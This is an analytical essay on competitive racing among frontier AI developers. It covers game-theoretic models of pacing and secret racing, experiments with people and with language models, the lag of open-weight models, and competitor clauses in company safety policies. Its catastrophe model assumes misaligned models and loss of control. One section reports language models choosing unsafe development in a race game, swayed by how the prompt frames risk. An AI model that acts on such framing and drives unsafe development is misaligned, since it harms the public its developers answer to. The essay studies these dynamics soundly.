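The middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it is widest when a rival's progress hurts most. Stronger rivalry also lowers the first cutoff, because companies that race together take more profit from each other and so gain less from the race.

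Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, they would halve, and a hazard of 0.03 would move from the middle region into the top one. Pacing would slow developers less because the safe pace would be faster. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as developers can.

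The pacing plan also applies when one company is ahead of another. The company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to wait. In the game, the follower's racing adds no danger as long as the leader stays at the threshold, though an outsider might mistake it for a breakdown of restraint.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the companies have not gone too far past the threshold. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.03, B and C would pause for up to about 2.6 units of time to let safety catch up. If catching up took longer, they would race forever, because they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster while they waited. Two companies that would have paced from the threshold may therefore never slow down if they first consider it late.

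### How a future race supports restraint now

At a hazard of 0.03 the example falls in the middle region. Suppose first that each company must pick one speed and keep it forever. B's future would be worth these multiples of its current profit:

| | C paces | C races |
|---|---|---|
| B paces | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| B races | 16.7 | 11.1 |

If choices were permanent, B and C would each race whatever they expected the other to do, and each would end up with 11.1 although both prefer 12.5. But in Fudenberg and Koh's game, if B speeds up, C sees it at once and speeds up too, so B never gets the 16.7. B therefore chooses between 12.5 from continued pacing and 11.1 from starting a race.

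A simple plan, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is enough to sustain this. Both companies pace as long as both have always paced, and after any departure both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the second cutoff, this plan sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each company. C's threat to race is believable because racing is its best reply once B is racing. Pacing alone would leave C with 7.1.

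Under a grim trigger, punishment never ends. This does no harm in a game where each company sees the other's capability exactly, but real developers see only launches, system cards and rumours, and C could easily mistake an ordinary product launch for the start of a race. The pacing plan described earlier is safer against such mistakes because it depends only on the companies' current positions. If a company goes slightly too far, it can wait, and both can return to the safe pace.

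The most profitable arrangement for the companies is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that for some payoffs (though not those in the example), two companies could each earn more by taking turns racing while the other waits than by pacing. The threat of a permanent race would again keep them to the arrangement, but they would accept some risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

### Why expectations matter

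In the middle region, racing is as stable as pacing once each company expects the other to race. If B believes that C will race regardless, slowing down only puts B behind, because C's models will create the danger anyway.

Even a company with a small lead may refuse to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, which uses different numbers, pacing until the rival draws level and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a company that maximises profit would still race immediately. When the difference is this small, a modest reward for caution from customers or insurers could change the decision.

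The same technology and profits can therefore lead B and C to either outcome, depending on what each expects of the other. Public statements can matter because they may change those expectations. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

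Companies in the middle region would have these preferences. But a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to hold back, so it might give the same answers. B has more reason to believe C if B would soon find out that C was racing, because C would then gain little by misleading B.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people keep non-binding pledges mainly when doing so is in their interest. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Every member suffered a large loss unless the group contributed enough chips, and players announced their intended contributions before making them. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, each did best to contribute a fair share as long as the others did, and 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When the required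 number could be anything from 100 to 200, players did better by free riding, and only 18% kept their pledges.

Talking can still help a group reach the better of two possible outcomes. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which players knew where the threshold was and groups began with a very unequal division of the burden. Groups that could then exchange non-binding pledges avoided catastrophe far more often than groups that could not.

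A credible commitment may influence competitors more than a statement, but convincing them is hard. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model of the race, in which competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously.

### How long progress can stay hidden

So far B and C have seen each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a deployment lag, *L*. A new model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only *L* units of time after its developer builds it. A company can therefore race in secret for that long before its rival reacts. Both then race at full speed, so the company that cheated permanently keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

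With a constant hazard, their formula for the value of secret racing simplifies to

*S*(*L*) = 1/*k* − *e*^(−*kL*) · (1/*k* − *R*), where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ

At a hazard of 0.03 in the example, *k* is 0.06 and *S*(*L*) is about 16.7 − 5.6*e*^(−0.06*L*). With no lag, *S*(*L*) equals 11.1, the value of an open race. It rises with the lag towards 16.7, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. At a lag of about 4.8 it reaches 12.5, the value of pacing. Pacing can last at any lag up to that point, but with a longer lag each company does better by cheating.

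| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 | Racing only | None |
| 0.021 | 12.3 | Racing and pacing | 0.4 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing | 4.8 |
| 0.04 | 10.0 | Racing and pacing | 12.5 |
| 0.06 | 8.3 | Pacing only | Any |

At a hazard of 0.021, the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing, so even a short head start before the rival reacts is enough to make them race. At 0.05 and above, the length of the head start doesn't matter, because a company would prefer pacing even if its rival never reacted.

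These limits are also illustrations calculated from the paper's formulas, and the unit of time is arbitrary. If the unit is a year, the limits at 0.03 and 0.021 are nearly five years and about five months. If profit growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the limits would shrink to about six months and two weeks. A lag that would be harmless in a slow industry could therefore make restraint fail in a fast one. The limit may also tighten over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies restraint between countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that stopped would therefore have less and less time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

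Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. This would help only if the rival learned the findings, which the confidentiality terms of 2026 mostly prevent. Even then, transparency would make pacing possible but not guarantee it, because it remains an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the lag.

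The game's version of the lag also leaves out any danger from a hidden model before its developer deploys it, but the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. If internal models also create risk, secret racing becomes somewhat less attractive to the company doing it, but everyone else faces the danger before they can respond.

Faster detection can even backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop permanently, but suspect that their rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If it is high, two companies that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow, but it also means that a company loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop.

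In one of the paper's examples, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection delay falls below roughly 2.3 units of time, both companies stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the delay falls below about 0.6. The problem is probably milder for pacing, because a company that slows down first can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

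### Where the assumptions fail

Frontier AI has more than two competitors, and any one of them can end the restraint. The most secretive company's lag is therefore the one that matters, and each company must expect all the others to hold back. This makes pacing harder to reach in the middle region, even if the cutoffs stay the same.

The cutoffs may also change with the number of companies. In the three-company model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), having more companies makes each one race harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety towards speed. Encouragingly, the limit in *Racing to Ruin* on how far companies race holds for any number of them, if each sees immediately when another stops.

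The assumption that only the leader creates danger is also doubtful. Developer D could do more harm than B, even with a weaker model, by publishing the weights. A follower's sprint would then be dangerous too, and the leader's restraint would protect everyone less than it does in the game.

The assumption that a disaster is total matters even more. If each disaster permanently took away half of both companies' profits rather than all, and could happen again, a hazard of 0.03 would affect their decisions only as much as a hazard of 0.015 does now. Racing would then be worth 13.3 and pacing 12.5, so the companies would stop holding back even though disasters were just as frequent. A large hack or a wave of fraud is more like this partial loss than like the end of the industry. The conclusions about pacing therefore apply mainly to catastrophic risks and are a poor guide to more ordinary harms.

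Companies also don't always suffer the harm from a disaster themselves. If it falls mostly on outsiders, the threat of disaster gives neither company much reason to hold back.

B and C may disagree about the size of the risk. If B puts the hazard at 0.03 and C puts it at 0.01, C values racing at 14.3 and will race. B would have paced alongside a rival that shared its estimate, but because C will race, B does best to race too, so the less worried company sets the speed for both. Moderate risk can sustain restraint only if each company sees the risk as moderate and believes the other does too. B might slow down alone if it put the hazard above 0.05 and was ahead, but that would protect it only until C caught up.

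People may not respond to the size of a risk as the game requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money each round, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe development about as often under the 90% maximum as under the 60% maximum. Their rival's behaviour mattered more, as they took more risks after the other player had done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind.

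The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, and because each player's risk was private, the experiment did not test whether players show restraint when a disaster would hurt them all. The caution of players who were ahead fits the pacing plan, in which the leader waits and the follower races. The copying is more worrying because, if developers behave the same way, one company's unsafe choice could start a race even when the hazard is high enough that both would do better to pace.

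Finally, the pacing plan needs a threshold that both companies can see. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation quickly failed as the threshold became less certain. When groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, eight out of ten avoided catastrophe. When the number could be anything from 145 to 155, four groups made certain of avoiding it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed to avoid it.

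Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break of this kind. Catastrophe cost each player €15, and an expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95, net of the small benefit it returned. Each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one divided by the width of the range. Once the range was wider than about 15.8 chips, that reduction was worth less than €0.95 to the buyer, so each player did better to stop contributing. A wide range has much the same effect as a low hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's game, because in both cases a single step towards the danger adds too little risk to deter anyone.

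In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster can come from crossing an unknown threshold, but the companies can still stop in time because they agree on how dangerous each further step is. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, that not knowing the threshold was particularly damaging when nobody knew the odds either, although early signs that members were willing to contribute helped groups to cope. Frontier developers are probably closer to this second case, since they have no agreed measure of how far capabilities have outrun safety.

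Better measurement might help, but it would have to be precise. Halfway through a ten-round game, Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups an unexpected warning that narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. Narrowing it to within 10% of the expected value improved cooperation, though not reliably, while narrowing it to within 30% did not improve cooperation.

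## What one developer's restraint achieves if rivals do not follow

A developer that cannot measure the danger precisely, or trust its rivals to hold back, may still decide to slow down alone. In November 2026, Gan modelled this choice for three competing companies. In the model, if one company almost stops its capability research and the others respond in their own interest, the reduction in risk is about 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The company that slows down gives up nearly all its chance of commercial leadership.

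### A race for a prize with a shared danger

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed for the whole period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

A company that halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50% to 25%, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, and because each company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does.

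The danger is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, which Gan takes to come from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Both having a powerful model and training a stronger one add to this danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from each, so a slower company reaches each dangerous stage better prepared. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future value of all of them.

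The companies also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's value at the end. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating it by 2.5. A company with a one-year lead over each of two rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

### Why companies race

Let *V*, the "value of a month", be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. If a common rule slows every company equally, no company falls behind its rivals. The only cost of delay is then later profits, so the companies should keep delaying until *V* falls to the monthly discount rate *r*.

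A company that decides alone sees a different trade-off. With *N* companies, each creates one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so its own delay removes only *V*/*N*, and it ignores the protection this gives its rivals. Delay costs it *r*, plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lost chances of the prize, where κ is how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Multiplying through by *N*, the company accepts another month only if

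*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. For three companies, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the level at which they would stop under a common rule.

This gap arises from competition for the prize and from the hazard that each company imposes on the others. Gan removes each cause separately and both together.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
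|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Imposed hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company's incentive to speed up and its disregard for some of the danger can each sustain only a slow race alone, but their effects multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much incentive to speed up as one that considers all of it.

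These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The top row is mostly an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing companies would pick that share. The contest therefore had to account for whatever the other force did not. Its share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap if he removes it first, but 39% if he removes it second.

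The contest's average share over the two orders also depends on the starting risk, falling from 65% when that risk is 75% to 44% when it is 25%. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

A common rule lasting almost six years would also be hard to sustain. If rules could delay the end by no more than 12 months, the best one would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

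### When one company slows down

Suppose B commits to a lower research share and its two rivals then choose whatever suits them best.

| B's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if only B commits | Risk if all adopt B's share | B's part of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from B's own restraint. Each company accounts for a third of the hazard, so by Gan's formulas the risk would fall from 75% to about 61% even if B's rivals ignored it. Their partial slowdown lowers the risk by only another four points. B's chance of winning the prize, however, falls from 33% to about 1%. If B's research share were 10%, it would keep a chance of about 19%, but the risk would fall by only seven points.

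The rivals slow down because, with B almost out of the contest, each already has about an even chance of winning and gains slightly less from a further head start. This depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, if B takes a small step back, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps anyway, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a small step back by B has no effect on them.

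The result also depends on each company being a separate source of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, danger comes only from the most advanced company, so B's restraint would not reduce it if an equally advanced rival kept going. Real developers probably fall between these two cases. Misaligned models at B endanger people whatever C does, but once C has released a hacking tool, B protects far fewer people by withholding a similar one.

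Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. But the companies in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond if a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, and the threat of this sustains their restraint. Gan's conclusion therefore applies best to companies that cannot see each other's progress in time to react.

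### Safety spending, more competitors and full publication

Companies can also spend more on safety without agreeing on speed. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing companies increase their research share to 75%, the most they can, and risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, risk would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, will not stop the race.

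More competitors make the race faster. Two companies would put 11% of their computing into research and face a 53% risk. Four would put in 95%, finish in 14.6 months and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that an additional company adds no danger of its own at a given speed. If each one does add danger, companies may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

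Full publication would have the opposite effect. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, no company could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to weigh the danger from the whole industry against its own gain. Companies would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one.

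Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Gan points out that they come late, which gives the developer a head start again, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. Weights also reveal only part of how a developer made the model. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a report, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Gan's result also covers only the danger from misalignment, not the help that publication gives to attackers.

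### How people behaved in a similar race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how people respond to a rival's caution, although its players risked only their own money. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each player earned one unit if both chose safely and two if both chose unsafely. If only one chose unsafely, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader won 100 units, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. Each version of the experiment set a maximum risk, and the chance of a setback was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely.

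Over nine rounds, the expected length, a player who stuck to one choice would earn on average:

| Player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

In the game, a player whose rival always chose the unsafe option earned more by doing the same, at every level of risk. If the rival always chose safely, one unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of no more than 18% even in the shortest race. Players therefore had little reason to hold back alone, but they still chose safely in about 42% of decisions.

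Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Participants made unsafe choices 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The lowest-risk group differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, while the two higher-risk groups differed by only 0.03. The researchers had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

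A rival's last move predicted players' choices better. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafely. At the average rate of unsafe choices, that means a probability of roughly 67% rather than 46%. But in a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the estimated effect was less than half as large for players who had just chosen safely. Part of the apparent copying may therefore only reflect which players were paired together.

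The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just chosen safely, and that pattern was significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead took slightly more risks.

In both Gan's model and the experiment, one player's caution seems to make the other somewhat more cautious, but not enough to match it. Gan's companies slow down because their rival's caution has already made the prize more secure, while the experiment's participants appear to copy each other. Gan's companies also respond strongly to the level of danger, whereas the participants hardly distinguished a 60% risk from a 90% one. If executives behave like the participants, a rival's visible caution may influence them more than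 a higher estimate of the danger.

### When language models played

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, humans made unsafe choices 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

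Most of the models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, almost always choosing unsafely at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

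Instructions could override these tendencies. A model made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that its company's executive was very willing to take risks than when told the executive was very cautious. In the original experiment with people, participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, barely predicted what they did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. As players were added, GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Gan's model would suggest a steady rise with the number of competitors, which neither showed. This is weak evidence against Gan's model, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

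It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The main comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of them. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. The results are therefore a poor guide to how companies would behave. They are still a warning to any company that asks a model for advice on such a decision, because the wording of the question may determine the answer.

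### Followers outside the circle of restraint

Some developers are unlikely to copy restraint by the leading American companies. Chinese developers, who publish most of the best open-weight models, take part in neither the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing nor the White House accord. A leading company can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for no longer than it takes these developers to catch up.

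The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures this lag by finding the first public closed model that scored at least as well as each new open-weight one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

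Other tests give longer lags. On a general index of capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla got 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag in hacking of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

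The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. Mowshowitz likewise thought that benchmarks overstated the abilities of the earlier Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, published on thezvi in July, he guessed that it was about six months behind and added that each month now contains more progress than before.

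A ten-week delay like B's would be shorter than most of these lags, and a year's delay would be longer than all of them. The lags start on the day a closed model becomes public, so a leader that has kept a model private has a lead somewhat longer than the lag. But competitors with closed models are usually much closer behind, and they are the ones who will take the leader's customers.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has already settled the dispute over limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos. That goes too far if open models are still half a year behind in hacking, because software makers can fix many flaws in that time. The largest open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, although hosting companies can run it for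 others.

A rival may eventually release a model that is less safe than the one the leader held back. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in hacking and biology, yet it refused none of the risky tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A leader's delay therefore helps most when somebody uses the time to build defences.

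### How long a leader can wait

If the leader stops, its followers will not necessarily catch up in the time they are now behind. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another paper by Gan, divides a follower's progress into its own research, at speed *a*, and copying, which closes a fraction δ of the gap *G* each month. A follower that faces a halted leader catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Copying slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying needs 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it relied entirely on its own research. By the same formula, a leader with a three-month lead could wait about six months before its follower caught up if copying supplied 80% of the follower's initial progress, but only three if it supplied none.

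Nobody has measured this share directly. Mowshowitz believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, but that this explains only part of its progress. A leader can gain some time by making copying harder. In the example, halving the rate of copying extends the 12 months to 14.9.

The paper is mainly about two countries that agree to pause together. Because their computing power keeps growing, the 12 months shrink to 8.6 after one year of pausing and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap has not changed. Each side must then monitor the other more closely to catch cheating in time, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause.

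With the payoffs Gan chose, this happens at month 18.9 of the pause, once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would agree to start. If both sides committed to equal safety research, the pause would extend to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each side.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the pause to begin at the original monitoring cost. Leading companies probably resemble this case more than the first, but the paper's monitoring costs and payoffs are assumptions about countries.

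Without an agreement, the value of a leader's pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish the race can end the danger from both programmes. If it can, and the leader stops for 12 months to do safety research while its follower keeps going, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, almost as low as the 27% achieved by a joint pause of the same length. This looks much better than the result for B, but if the follower's programme remains dangerous until it also finishes, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

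Even under the more favourable assumption, a leader can slow down at the wrong time. A limit on its monthly risk would slow it mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and let the follower, whose safety research is weaker, catch up. In the example, this raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The leader's companies also could not keep to the 69-month pace of Gan's common rule, because the foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

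## Safety policies that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release

When a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a cautious developer has to decide whether its own safeguards are still worth keeping. Several companies' frontier safety policies include competitor clauses that allow them to weaken their safeguards in this situation.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models, some explicitly and some only by implication. xAI was not among the six.

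### What the policies allow

OpenAI has the most detailed clause, which it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If another developer produces a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

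| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Disclosure | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Nobody named in the clause | Public acknowledgement, with information to support the claim | Stronger than the rival's, with no meaningful rise in overall risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role | Comparison with rivals, its role in the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and efforts to get regulation | Measures Anthropic plans whatever others do |
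| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Nobody named in the clause | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe scenario could occur without Meta's model | Nobody named in the clause | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Nobody named in the clause | None in the clause | None in the clause |
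| xAI, August 2025 | No competitor clause identified | – | – | – |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews decisions about safeguards, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 texts may not be the latest. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

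Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns security against theft of a model's weights. The company argues that such protection does little good unless the whole field adopts it. This is plausible because a thief can target whichever company guards a similar model least. An earlier version of the clause went further: Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025.

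Meta and Microsoft include the comparison when they assess how dangerous a model is. Meta rates a model "critical" only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose Meta's model and developer A's could each help someone make the same biological weapon. Once A's model is on sale, Meta could conclude that its own is no longer critical. According to METR, Meta promises to stop developing a critical model whose risks it cannot reduce. A's release could therefore remove the reason to stop without anyone at Meta deciding to lower a safeguard. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

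Microsoft considers how much a model helps an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer. Those tools keep improving because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a model that would have seemed alarming could seem ordinary a year later.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was stricter than any of these clauses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It could loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government.

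In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February, dropping its promise to pause. It separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs, and it does not commit to the stricter ones if its rivals don't take them too. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

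In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies allowing weaker safeguards mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The change reversed the role that competitors play in the policy. Anthropic used to need a rival's bad conduct as a reason to lower its safeguards. Now it needs its rivals' good conduct, or a clear lead over them, before it is committed to the strictest ones. An appendix sets out three cases:

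- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
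- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic were in developer B's position and A released a highly capable model with weak filters. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, because A would already have such a model, and A's weak filters would mean that not every competitor had strong safety measures. One careless company could therefore free Anthropic from both commitments to delay. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in any circumstances, and it has since used that freedom, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it did not promise.

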